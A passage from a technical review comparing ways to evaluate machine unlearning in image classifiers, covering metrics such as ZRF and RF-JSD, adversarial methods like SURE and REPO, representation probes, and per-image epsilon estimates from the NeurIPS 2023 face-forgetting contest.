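The first substitution holds throughout, as the retrained model's two accuracies never differ by more than 0.6 points. The second also holds when the forget set is 1% of the training data, but at 50% the original model is about 4 points too accurate on CIFAR-10 and 13 points too accurate on Tiny-ImageNet. A method that reached the LoTUS target for the 50% forget set on Tiny-ImageNet would leave the model with 61% accuracy on that set, compared with 48% for a retrained model.

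A small forget set isn't always safe either. *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) used a version of CIFAR-100 that merges its hundred classes into 20 broad groups. One experiment removed all the rockets from a group of vehicles, and another removed all the babies from a group of people, each only 1% of the training images. Accuracy on babies fell from 93% for the original ResNet18 to 82% for one retrained without them, which could still learn about people from the men, women, boys and girls. Accuracy on rockets fell from 82% to 3%, because the remaining vehicles look nothing like rockets.

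LoTUS requires that other images of the class remain in the retain set, but this would not have ruled out the rockets, because other vehicles had the same label. If unseen rockets were about as easy for the original model, the target would have been near 82%, when the right answer was 3%. So the second substitution is safe when the forget set is a small part of the data from which the model learns about images of that kind. The company's 200 photographs probably qualify if they show ordinary cats and chairs, because thousands of similar ones remain, but they would not if they were the only photographs of hairless cats in the training set.

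Mirlach and colleagues also use the original model's predictions on held-out images as a target, and they tested using a retrained model's predictions instead. This made little difference for random forget sets. Even when half of Tiny-ImageNet was to be forgotten, the unlearned model's average gap from retraining was 1.34 points with the original model as reference and 1.36 with the retrained one. The method's batch averaging left only 3% to 11% of the two models' disagreement on individual held-out images. When a whole class was removed, the differences remained after averaging, and the retrained model was the better reference.

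### ZRF and the Streisand effect

Measuring the result of unlearning without retraining is a separate problem from setting the target. Chundawat and colleagues proposed the zero retrain forgetting metric (ZRF), which compares the unlearned model with a randomly initialized network that has no information about the forget set.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are. With $M$ as their average,

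$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the probabilities in the first distribution to those in the second. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. ZRF is 1 minus its average over the forget set:

$$\mathrm{ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{JS}\big(f_{\text{unlearned}}(x), f_{\text{untrained}}(x)\big).$$

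A ZRF score near 1 means that the model's answers on the forgotten images are as random as those of an untrained network. The ideal score is instead the one a retrained model would get, which depends on the model, the dataset and the forget set. Chundawat and colleagues point out that if all Boeing aircraft were removed from a class of aeroplanes, a retrained model would still call most Boeings aeroplanes. As a substitute for the retrained model's score, they suggest the score on a test set, so ZRF also relies on unseen data.

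The same example illustrates the Streisand effect, named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house drew far more attention to it. If an unlearned model calls every Boeing a mushroom or an animal but recognises other unseen aeroplanes, anyone who queries it can work out that somebody deliberately removed the Boeings. Chundawat and colleagues point out that such a model still has its information about Boeings, because it needs that information to misclassify them consistently.

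ZRF is poorly suited to catching this. An untrained network typically gives all classes similar probabilities. If they are exactly equal, ZRF depends only on how the model spreads its probabilities, not on which class gets which probability. A model that is 99% sure a Boeing is an aeroplane then gets the same ZRF as one that is 99% sure it is a mushroom.

Chundawat and colleagues' own unlearning method, Bad Teacher, trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget set. After Bad Teacher removed the rockets, the ResNet18's ZRF was 0.99, compared with 0.93 for a retrained model and 0.87 for the original. A membership attack put the probability that the rockets were training data at 0.98 for the original model, 0.52 for the retrained model and 0.00 for the unlearned one. Judged against the retrained model, this is a large overshoot, though Chundawat and colleagues treat lower attack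 probabilities as better.

Mirlach and colleagues found the same problem when they used Bad Teacher to remove a random 1% of Tiny-ImageNet from a Swin-T. The unlearned model got 64% of the forgotten images and 61% of the test images right, close to the retrained model's 61% on both. But a membership attack had an AUC of only 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The unlearned model classified the forgotten images with conspicuously little confidence. A method can thus meet an accuracy target like LoTUS's and still make the forgotten images stand out.

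### The RF-JSD metric

Spartalis and colleagues proposed a different metric, the retrain-free Jensen–Shannon divergence, or RF-JSD. It takes the forgotten images of each class and averages the unlearned model's predictions on them. It then averages the original model's predictions on unseen images of the same class, measures the divergence between the two averages, and takes the mean over all $k$ classes:

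$$\text{RF-JSD} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \mathrm{JS}(P_c, Q_c).$$

$P_c$ is the average prediction for forgotten images of class $c$, and $Q_c$ is the average for unseen ones. RF-JSD's ideal value is always zero, so its scores are easier to read than ZRF's, and it doesn't require running an untrained network. It also penalises a model that labels Boeings as mushrooms, because the original model does not mislabel unseen aeroplanes this way.

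The metric makes the same two substitutions as the LoTUS target. If Spartalis and colleagues had applied it to the rockets, a perfectly retrained model would have scored badly, because its outputs on rockets would differ from the original model's outputs on unseen rockets.

The averaging also hides differences between individual images. Suppose the original model gives unseen cats an average probability of 0.85 for "cat". An unlearned model could give 0.99 to 17 out of 20 forgotten cats and 0.05 to the other three, which would also average about 0.85. If it spread the remaining probability over the other classes in the same proportions as the original model, the score for that class would be almost zero, even though 17 of the cats look like training data and the other three look tampered with.

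To validate the metric, Spartalis and colleagues compared it with the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on each forgotten image. The ten benchmarks paired each of the two networks with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 10% or 50% of the images forgotten, and with MUFAC, a dataset of faces. The correlation between the two measures averaged 0.92 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.99.

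These correlations are high, but each seems to rest on only nine data points. The reported p-values are consistent with nine, which is also the number of unlearning methods compared. With so few points, one very bad method can produce most of the correlation. On MUFAC with the Vision Transformer, for instance, Bad Teacher's divergence from the retrained model was 1.89 (in units of 1/10,000), while the other eight methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.85. A high correlation there shows that RF-JSD can detect a clear failure, but it is weaker evidence that RF-JSD can rank the better methods.

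Correlation also doesn't change if every method's score is too high by the same amount, which could happen if the original model is a poor stand-in for the retrained one. The correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with half the data forgotten therefore don't show that zero was the right target in those experiments.

### Synthetic images and mismatched faces

Spartalis and colleagues say that the assumption of distributional similarity "can be relaxed" in practice. They think the unseen images only need to look broadly similar to the forgotten ones, so synthetic cats can replace real cats, but portraits of people can't. They offer two main pieces of evidence.

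For the first, they replaced the real unseen images for CIFAR-10 with images from CIFAKE, a set of AI-generated imitations. They scored the result by the average gap, which is the mean difference from a retrained model in forget-set, retain-set, test-set and membership-attack accuracy. With ResNet18, the gap was 3.5 points using real unseen images and 3.0 using synthetic ones. With the Vision Transformer, it was 0.5 points using real images and 0.75 using synthetic ones. For this method and dataset, synthetic images therefore worked about as well as real ones, which is useful to a developer who has no spare data.

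The experiment is a weak test of the assumption, though. LoTUS takes only one number from the unseen set, the original model's accuracy on it, so any images with a similar accuracy would have worked equally well. Even a wrong number would have mattered little, because an error of 10 points in the target changes the temperature by a factor of only $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2. LoTUS also ended far enough from its target on CIFAR-10 that moving the target slightly would probably not have changed the outcome much.

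The second piece of evidence comes from MUFAC, a dataset of face photographs labeled by eight age groups. After Spartalis and colleagues removed duplicates across its splits, the forget set contained 1,062 images and the retain set 5,513. The forget set and the unseen set have different mixes of classes, which violates the assumption. Spartalis and colleagues take LoTUS's good overall results on MUFAC as a further sign that the assumption can be relaxed, but the ResNet18 accuracies are evidence against this.

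| Dataset | Retrained model, forget set | Retrained model, test set | LoTUS, forget set | LoTUS, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| MUFAC | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

On CIFAR-10, where the forget set was random, the retrained model was equally accurate on forgotten and test images, as expected when the two sets are exchangeable. On MUFAC, it was 9 points less accurate on the forgotten images. The forget set has 1,062 images, which gives its accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The Vision Transformer had a similar gap, with an accuracy of 0.57 on the forget set and 0.65 on the test set. A method that made forgotten faces look like unseen ones would have been 8 or 9 points more accurate on them than the retrained model.

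A different mix of classes can produce such a gap by itself. For example, a model might get 90% of children's ages right but only 40% of adults'. If children make up half of the unseen set and 30% of the forget set, its accuracy is 65% on the unseen set and 55% on the forget set, even if it trained on neither. A developer can correct for this by weighting each class in the unseen set by its share of the forget set. SCRUB's matched validation set serves the same purpose, and RF-JSD avoids the problem by comparing one class at a time. None of these methods corrects for differences between the two sets' images within a class.

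On MUFAC, LoTUS finished with 86% accuracy on the forgotten faces, 39 points above the retrained model and about 30 above any plausible target based on the unseen faces. Because LoTUS stayed so far from the target, this result can't show that a mismatched target is harmless. Its average gap of 12.5 points was still the second best of the nine methods, because its other three accuracies were within 5 points of the retrained model's and offset the large gap in accuracy on the forgotten faces, the most direct measure of forgetting.

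### ImageNet without a retrained model

RF-JSD is meant for cases where retraining is impractical. Spartalis and colleagues used it in such a case, with a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The model had to unlearn 5,000 of the images, with access to only 45,000 of the rest. The table gives RF-JSD, in units of 1/10,000, and two accuracies for the original model and six of the nine methods.

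| Model | RF-JSD | Membership attack accuracy | Accuracy on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| LoTUS | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| SCRUB | 1.24 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Random wrong labels | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Further training on retained data | 2.22 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Bad Teacher | 3.16 | 0.52 | 0.77 |

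LoTUS has the best RF-JSD score, but the original model, with no unlearning applied, comes second, ahead of all eight other unlearning methods, including the three that the table leaves out. Selective synaptic dampening and SCRUB, the next two, have the same attack accuracy and retain accuracy as the original, so they probably changed it very little. A good RF-JSD score on ImageNet therefore mostly shows that a model stayed close to the original.

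Part of the reason is that there was little difference for a class average to reflect. The forget set was about 0.4% of the training data, or roughly five of the 1,200 images in each class. With so few removed, the original model should be a good stand-in for the retrained one on unseen images. But even if the original model had memorised some of the five forgotten images in a class, it may have given the others much the same probabilities as it gives unseen images, so the average would move only slightly.

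Noise also affects the score. Two averages over five images each will differ even if the model trained on none of them, so a perfectly unlearned model would still score above zero. Spartalis and colleagues don't report this floor. A developer could estimate it by splitting the unseen images into two groups and computing the original model's RF-JSD between them. A result near 1.1 would mean that LoTUS had removed nearly everything the metric can detect, while a result near zero would mean that it had removed only about a tenth. The scores varied by just 0.01 between runs, so the improvement from 1.22 to 1.11 is probably real, but we can't tell whether it is large or small without knowing the floor.

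It's also possible that exact retraining would not have scored much better than the original model. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses retrained models to examine whether an evaluator can fail to distinguish the requested deletion from a deletion of other data, even when the unlearning is exact. It reports little separation between the original and retrained models. Where the separation is small, comparing outputs provides little evidence that a deletion took place.

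The fall in the membership attack's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 suggests that LoTUS changed something. But this accuracy has no fixed target either. In the paper's other experiments, attack accuracy on retrained models ranged from 0.30 to 0.88, so 0.61 could be too high, too low or exactly right for ImageNet. Running the same attack on unseen images would provide a reference.

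## Training until a classifier cannot separate forgotten from unseen examples

LoTUS uses only accuracy to describe how the model behaves on unseen images. A membership attack can also use other differences, such as how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong classes. Some methods therefore train the model together with an attack, a classifier that learns to separate forgotten examples from a validation set not used in the original training. The model is updated until the classifier can only guess.

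Because the model trains against the validation images, a fair test afterwards needs fresh ones.

### An attacker and a defender

In *Discriminative Adversarial Unlearning*, Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set up unlearning as a game between two networks, a defender and an attacker. The defender starts as the original model. The attacker receives the defender's prediction for an image, the image's label, and a measure of how much random noise in the image changes the prediction. It uses these to estimate the probability that the image came from the forget set.

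Write $f$ for the defender, $a$ for the attacker, $V$ for the validation set and $\ell$ for the ordinary classification loss. The two networks pull the following quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_f \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{D \setminus S}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha \Big( \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\log a(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{V}\big[\log(1 - a(x))\big] \Big).$$

The attacker raises the part in the large brackets by giving forgotten images high scores and validation images low ones. The defender lowers that part by making the two groups harder to separate, while the first term keeps the defender accurate on the retain set. Training alternates between the two networks.

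If the attacker were perfect, its score for any input $z$ would be $p_S(z) / (p_S(z) + p_V(z))$, where $p_S$ and $p_V$ are the distributions of its inputs for forgotten and validation images. The bracket would then equal $2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_S, p_V) - 2\log 2$. So the defender would minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups, and the game would end when every score was 0.5.

In practice, the game stopped well short of that point. Sharma and colleagues made a ResNet-18 unlearn a random 10% of its training images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

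| Data | Model | Forget set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| | Unlearned | 96.5 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 75.3 | 74.6 |
| | Unlearned | 89.5 | 71.3 |

On CIFAR-100, the unlearned model was still 18 points more accurate on forgotten images than on test images. Someone who guessed "forgotten" whenever the model classified an image correctly would be right about 59% of the time. The method came closer to retraining than the four alternatives in the comparison, and on CIFAR-10 it took 8 minutes, compared with 82 for retraining. Sharma and colleagues suggest that stronger attackers, or several at once, might close more of the gap.

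They also noticed that the defender tended to change mostly its final layer, leaving differences in earlier layers. They added a term that pushes the internal features of forgotten and validation images to resemble each other, but it helped only slightly, lowering forget-set accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 90.2% to 89.5%.

### How SURE works

*Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces SURE, which applies adversarial training to the network's internal features. SURE adapts a 2016 technique for making a classifier work on a new kind of data, such as amateur snapshots when it was trained on professional photographs. That technique makes the network's features similar for both kinds of data. SURE uses it to make the features of the forget set similar to those of the validation set.

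The network has three parts:

- The feature extractor $h$ is the original model without its last layer. It turns an image into a list of numbers, the image's representation.
- The label classifier $g$ is the last layer, which turns the representation into a prediction such as "cat".
- The domain classifier $d$ is a new two-layer network, which estimates from the representation whether the image belongs to the forget set.

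With equally large forget and validation sets, the objective is

$$\min_{h,g} \max_d \; \frac{1}{|D \setminus S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D \setminus S} \ell\big(g(h(x)), y\big) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S \cup V} \ell_d\big(d(h(x)), \mathbf{1}[x \in S]\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. In the second, $\ell_d$ is the domain classifier's loss, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[x \in S]$ is 1 for forgotten images and 0 for validation images. Training adjusts the domain classifier to make $\ell_d$ small and the feature extractor to make it large. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

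A device called gradient reversal lets a single training step serve both aims. Training normally works backwards through a network, computing how each weight should change to reduce the loss. SURE does this for the domain classifier, then flips the sign of the signal before it reaches the feature extractor. If a larger value of some feature would help the domain classifier recognise forgotten images, the feature extractor gets a push towards a smaller value. With learning rate $\mu$, its weights $\theta_h$ change as follows:

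$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \mu\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_h} - \lambda \frac{\partial \ell_d}{\partial \theta_h}\right).$$

Working on representations has a theoretical advantage over working on predictions. If the representations of forgotten and validation images have the same distribution, their predictions do too, because the model computes each prediction from the representation alone. The reverse doesn't hold, because different representations can lead to the same prediction.

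### What SURE needs from the validation set

In the SURE experiments, the validation set comes from the same distribution as the forget set. If the 200 withdrawn photographs all showed cats but the validation set covered all ten classes, the domain classifier could do well just by recognising cats. The reversed signal would then push the network to stop representing cats distinctively, while training on the thousands of retained cats would push it to keep them distinct.

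The validation images don't need labels, so a company can use its unlabelled photographs, but without labels the domain classifier can't check whether predictions are correct. For example, a model might classify 100 forgotten cats and 100 forgotten chairs correctly, but mistake 15 of 100 validation cats for chairs and 15 of 100 validation chairs for cats. It would still answer "cat" 100 times and "chair" 100 times in each group. If its representations are also distributed alike, the domain classifier can't tell the groups apart, even though the model's accuracy is 100% on the forgotten images and 85% on the validation images. The attacker in Discriminative Adversarial Unlearning receives the labels and could in principle detect this difference in accuracy.

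The objective has a different weakness when the forget set is an entire class, such as all the cat images. The original model already recognises most unseen cats, so training it to treat the forgotten cats like unseen ones does not remove its ability to recognise cats. Any loss of that ability has to come mainly from continued training on a retain set without cats.

### SURE's results

Sepahvand and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They also tested SURE on Tiny-ImageNet, on CINIC-10 (CIFAR-10 enlarged with ImageNet pictures) and with a small Vision Transformer. The forget sets were random images, part of one class or a whole class. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between a retrained model and models from which the four best methods had removed images from one class. L1-sparse continues training on the retain set while pushing many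 weights towards zero. "Random labels" trains on the forgotten images with random labels.

| Accuracy gap | SURE | L1-sparse | SCRUB | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Forget set | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Test set | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Test images of the affected class | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Forget set, average of the five best passes | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |

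SURE comes closest to retraining on every measure except the retain set. But every row except the last uses the best pass through the data in each run, and a company without a retrained model may not be able to tell which pass that is. Averaged over the five best passes, SURE's lead over L1-sparse on the forget set shrinks from 2 points to half a point.

Another experiment swapped the labels of 1% of the images in two classes, then used each method to forget those images. As with the cat labelled "chair", successful unlearning should restore the correct answer. Judged by the true labels, the model misclassified 12% of these images after SURE or L1-sparse, and 10.5% after SCRUB. In a further test, 50 of the 1,000 forgotten images were scrambled pictures unlike anything else in the training set, and SURE's accuracy was again the closest to that of a retrained model.

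Sepahvand and colleagues also attacked the representations directly. One attack used a nearest-neighbour classifier to separate forgotten images from test images. This classifier labels each image by the images whose representations are closest to its own. Another attack trained the same kind of classifier on training and test images, then applied it to the forget set. With 10 images of one class to forget, SURE's results on both attacks were the closest to a retrained model's. But with so few images, each one makes up 10% of the forget set, and averaging over five different forget sets only partly makes up for this.

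For random forget sets, the attacks on outputs worked poorly against every method and gave similar results on the retrained model. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether SURE removes more than other methods in the setting where the unseen-data criterion is best justified. SURE also needed more updates than the other methods there. Sepahvand and colleagues suggest using a separate domain classifier for each class, which would compare forgotten cats, for example, only with validation cats, but would require more computation.

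### REPO and toxic text

Several of the same researchers later adapted SURE to language models. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, REPO, which uses prompts that each have one toxic and one harmless continuation. A small classifier learns to predict which kind of continuation each token (a word or part of a word) belongs to, based on the model's representation of it. Gradient reversal makes the two kinds harder to distinguish, while a second term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

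REPO uses SURE's mechanism, but its target is looking harmless rather than looking unseen. A model that met this target could still behave quite differently from one that had never trained on toxic text, so REPO does not test the unseen-data criterion.

On the early language model GPT-2 small, REPO reduced the average toxicity score on a separate set of prompts from 0.51 to 0.19. The SURE objective reduced it only to 0.38 and, unlike REPO, made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The toxic behaviour was also harder to bring back after REPO than after the alternatives. REPO's classifier classifies every token separately. When it instead received averages over short stretches of text, the changes spread to harmless words and the results got worse.

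### How outputs can hide what representations keep

*Erased, but Not Gone* proves that a model can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained one and still differ inside. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the representation by a matrix $W$. Choose a nonzero vector $z$ with $Wz = 0$ and add it to the representation of every forgotten image. Then

$$W(h(x) + z) = Wh(x) + Wz = Wh(x),$$

so no prediction changes, but anyone who can read the representations can find the forgotten images by looking for $z$. There is plenty of room for such a vector. A ResNet-18 represents each image with 512 numbers and a ten-class output uses at most ten independent combinations of them, so at least 502 directions have no effect on the output.

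The proof shows that hidden differences are possible, but it takes experiments to show whether real unlearning methods leave them. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) used nine methods to remove 100 randomly chosen classes, out of ImageNet's 1,000, from a ResNet-50. For six of the methods, a membership attack classified at least 95% of the forgotten images as non-members, close to the 100% for a retrained model.

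They then compared representations with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ inside one model, calculated as the inner product of their centred representations, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same figure for the other model. CKA measures how well the two sets of similarities agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

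A value of 1 means the models arrange the images the same way, apart from rotation and scale. By this measure, all nine unlearned models were more similar to the original model than to the retrained one. On pictures of household objects, for example, the original model's similarity to the retrained model was 0.90, and the best unlearned model's was only 0.92. Kim and colleagues found that the methods mostly changed the final layer. Unlearning that layer alone gave similar representations and accuracy scores that were nearly as good.

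Some of this resemblance arises because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights, whereas a retrained model starts from scratch. The unlearned model would therefore stay closer to the original even if it retained nothing about the forget set. It also shouldn't be expected to match any one retrained model perfectly, because retraining twice gives different representations.

*Erased, but Not Gone* allows for this variation by training ten models without the forget set. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 after the removal of all aeroplanes. For the "probe" column, the researchers froze the network, trained a new last layer on all the original labels, and measured how many forgotten aeroplanes it recognised.

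| Model | Accuracy on forgotten aeroplanes | Accuracy with probe | CKA with retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 98% | 0.58 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 45% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46% | 0.52 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0% | 70% | 0.60 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 75% | 0.09 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83% | 0.63 |

Pairs of retrained models had similarities between about 0.78 and 0.84, and all seven unlearning methods in the study fell below this range, including POUR-P, which was designed to change representations. But how well a method does depends on the detector. SCRUB passed the probe test almost perfectly but failed on CKA. POUR-P had the worst probe result, although its CKA score was one of the two highest among the seven methods.

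To test the practical consequences, the researchers trained the models again on five forgotten aeroplanes and counted the passes needed to recognise 90% of new ones. Selective synaptic dampening needed 25 to 35 passes. Seven of the ten retrained models needed 44 to 48, and the other three did not reach 90%, so the unlearned model seemed to have kept something useful. Amnesiac never reached 90%, even though its representations were much further from the retrained models', which suggests that a large distance from retraining can reflect damage as well as leftover knowledge.

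Both studies removed whole classes, which limits what their results can show about the unseen-data criterion. If a probe recognises 83% of forgotten aeroplanes, the network still represents aeroplanes recognisably. But it may represent unseen aeroplanes the same way, in which case the forgotten ones could not be told apart from them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that CKA is not sensitive enough to check the removal of single examples.

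### Small traces after random deletions

In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) trained small networks on ten tabular datasets, including bank marketing and heart disease records, and used four methods to remove a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. For all 12 combinations of method and percentage, a membership attack's average score over the datasets was within 5 points of the 50% expected from guessing.

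Their main metric asks whether the unlearned model $u$ and a retrained model $r$ agree less about forgotten records than about retained ones. Writing $\cos(x)$ for the cosine similarity between the two models' representations of record $x$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction,

$$M_2 = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in S} \cos(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{median}_{x \in D \setminus S} \cos(x).$$

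A value of zero means equal agreement, which pairs of retrained models can reach. All 12 combinations gave negative values, 10 of them statistically significant. A fifth method, Bad Teacher, showed the same pattern.

The gaps are tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.005, and they depend on a choice in the formula, which subtracts a median from a mean. Some retained records have unusually low similarity, which pulls the retained records' mean below their median. When Cosma and Finke subtracted the mean instead, five of the 12 gaps changed sign, and only three remained significant on a simpler test that had previously found all 12 significant. They also report no exploitable risk when an outsider sees only the classifier's outputs. They see a risk when a company exposes representations, for instance through a search service that compares images by their features.

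RULER's second metric, $M_4$, needs no retrained model. It finds the retained record most similar to each forgotten one and ranks that similarity against the same figure for retained records, so a rank of 0.50 is typical. For a network that had learned to classify faces by gender, the people due for deletion ranked at 0.73 to 0.94 before unlearning, and no method brought the figure back to 0.50. But a rank of 0.50 means that forgotten records look like retained ones, while the unseen-data criterion requires them to look like records the model never saw. On the tabular data, retrained models deviated from 0.50 about as much as unlearned ones, so a deviation there reflects the dataset more than incomplete unlearning.

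### Applying the criterion to representations

Supporters of the unseen-data criterion can reply that these results count against testing only outputs, not against comparing forgotten data with unseen data. SURE's attacks show that the comparison works equally well on representations. For a random forget set, comparing representations also has the same justification as comparing outputs, because the proof that a retrained model treats such a set like unseen data covers attackers who can read the weights.

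This reply seems right about the criterion, but it doesn't establish that any method meets it. None of the three studies includes SURE in its main experiments. An adversarial objective also removes only the differences its classifier can detect.

A weak classifier can miss an obvious difference. Suppose one feature is close to 0 for all validation images, but $-1$ for half the forgotten images and $+1$ for the other half. A linear classifier trained with the usual loss cannot reduce that loss by favouring high or low values, so it scores every image 0.5 and gives the network no training signal. A two-layer classifier could separate the groups perfectly by learning that values far from 0 mean "forgotten".

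REPO provides some direct evidence that the classifier's strength matters. Toxicity on the separate prompts fell to 0.24 with a one-layer classifier and to 0.19 with a two-layer one, and the model predicted ordinary text about equally well in both cases. Sepahvand and colleagues compared only these two classifiers. The stronger one had only 16 units in its hidden layer, so a larger classifier might find differences that this one missed.

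But a classifier can be too strong. The company has 200 forgotten photographs and perhaps 200 validation ones, each represented by 512 numbers. With more numbers than photographs, even a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, however they were chosen, by memorising which photograph belongs to which group. It could do the same on a retrained model, so training until no classifier could separate these 400 photographs would demand more than retraining achieves and would probably distort the model.

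SURE's domain classifier takes only the representation just before the last layer as input. If forgotten and unseen photographs match there, the model's predictions for them also match, but their representations in earlier layers can still differ, and someone with the weights can examine those.

A more informative check is to freeze the model after unlearning and train several kinds of new classifier on several of its layers, using half of the forget set and an equal number of fresh unseen photographs. Their accuracy on held-out photographs of both kinds can't come from memorising individual photographs. If the forget set was chosen at random, the classifiers would average 50% on a model retrained without it. With 100 photographs of each kind left for testing, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a classifier would need roughly 57% accuracy to be distinguishable from chance.

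Even a thorough version of this check applies the same rule to every photograph, so it could miss a trace that only an attack tuned to a single photograph would find.

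## The case for comparing each example with a retrained model

Supporters of the retraining criterion say unlearning succeeds only if the unlearned model responds to each forgotten photograph as the classifier would have if it had never trained on it. A retrained model is nearly certain about a clear picture of an ordinary cat, and it nearly always rejects the label on a cat marked "chair". The average over unseen photographs falls somewhere between these two responses, so it is the wrong standard for either photograph.

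The exchangeability argument is inconclusive because models other than a retrained one can also treat a random forget set, as a whole, like unseen data.

### How errors cancel

Suppose the company has removed four photographs and compares them with four similar unseen ones. The unlearned model gives the labels of the unseen photographs probabilities of 0.98, 0.92, 0.60 and 0.10. The table shows invented figures for the forgotten photographs.

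| Forgotten photograph | Probability of the label, retrained model | Probability of the label, unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary chair | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Cat in deep shadow | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Cat labelled "chair" | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The unlearned model gives the forgotten photographs the same four values as the unseen ones, in a different order. The averages, accuracy and mean loss all match. An attack that uses only these probabilities has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

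But the model is wrong about all four. It has forgotten too much about the first two and too little about the last two, and it still repeats the false label "chair" with 92% confidence. An attacker who knows that retrained models give the ordinary chair about 0.92 would immediately see that 0.10 is too low. The SWAP test wouldn't detect this either if its attacks applied one rule to every photograph.

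The figures are extreme, but we should expect errors in both directions from a method with a single stopping point. LoTUS, for example, uses one accuracy figure to guide unlearning for the whole forget set. Hayes and colleagues report in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that methods unlearn different images at different rates, so a stopping point that suits an ordinary cat image may come too early for a mislabelled one. They also tried a simple way of choosing a separate stopping point for each image, but it did not improve privacy.

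### Estimating ε for each image

The organisers of the 2023 competition on forgetting faces at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, measured success image by image. They trained 512 models without the forget set and ran each team's method 512 times, producing 512 unlearned models. For their later report, Triantafillou and colleagues used 1,024 of each.

Each model assigns a probability to the correct age group of a forgotten face, so each face yields two sets of probabilities, one from the retrained models and one from the unlearned models. If unlearning worked, the two sets look alike. An attack uses a threshold to distinguish them, for instance by labelling a model "unlearned" whenever its probability is above 0.9. Some attacks use two thresholds, because some unlearning methods produce probabilities that cluster much more tightly than those of retrained models, even when both sets have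 the same centre.

Let $a$ be the share of retrained models that an attack takes for unlearned ones, and $b$ the share of unlearned models that it takes for retrained ones. The formal definition of unlearning limits how small both can be at once, which gives an estimate of $\varepsilon$ for that face:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-a}{b},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-b}{a}\right\}.$$

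An attack that is wrong half the time in each direction gives an estimate of about 0. One that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction gives $\log 9$, about 2.2, if $\delta$ is negligible. The organisers tried many thresholds and kept the highest estimate for each face. Since they tried only simple attacks on a single number, a stronger attack might find a larger difference.

Each face then gets points that halve with every additional 0.5 of $\varepsilon$, so a face at 2.2 gets a sixteenth of the points of a face below 0.5. The forgetting score is the mean over all faces. Because it averages the sizes of the differences, forgetting too much about one face can't make up for forgetting too little about another. The final score multiplies the forgetting score by the model's accuracy on retained and test images, relative to a retrained model.

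Several of the top contest entries beat established methods such as SCRUB and SalUn, though part of that lead may come from the months the teams had spent improving their scores on this metric. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the weights it worked on before training again, and its score fell more than any other entry's once usefulness was counted.

Accuracy was a poor substitute for the forgetting score. The simplest baseline, further training on the retain set, did badly by both measures, with 93.6% accuracy on the forgotten faces against 85.6% for retrained models. But several other methods had similar gaps in accuracy and very different forgetting scores.

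Some faces were hard to forget for all twelve methods that the organisers compared, with an $\varepsilon$ close to the highest measurable value, about 6. Other faces were easy for nearly all the methods. The hardest faces differed between the two entries with the best forgetting scores. A method's good average does little for a person whose photograph is among the hard ones.

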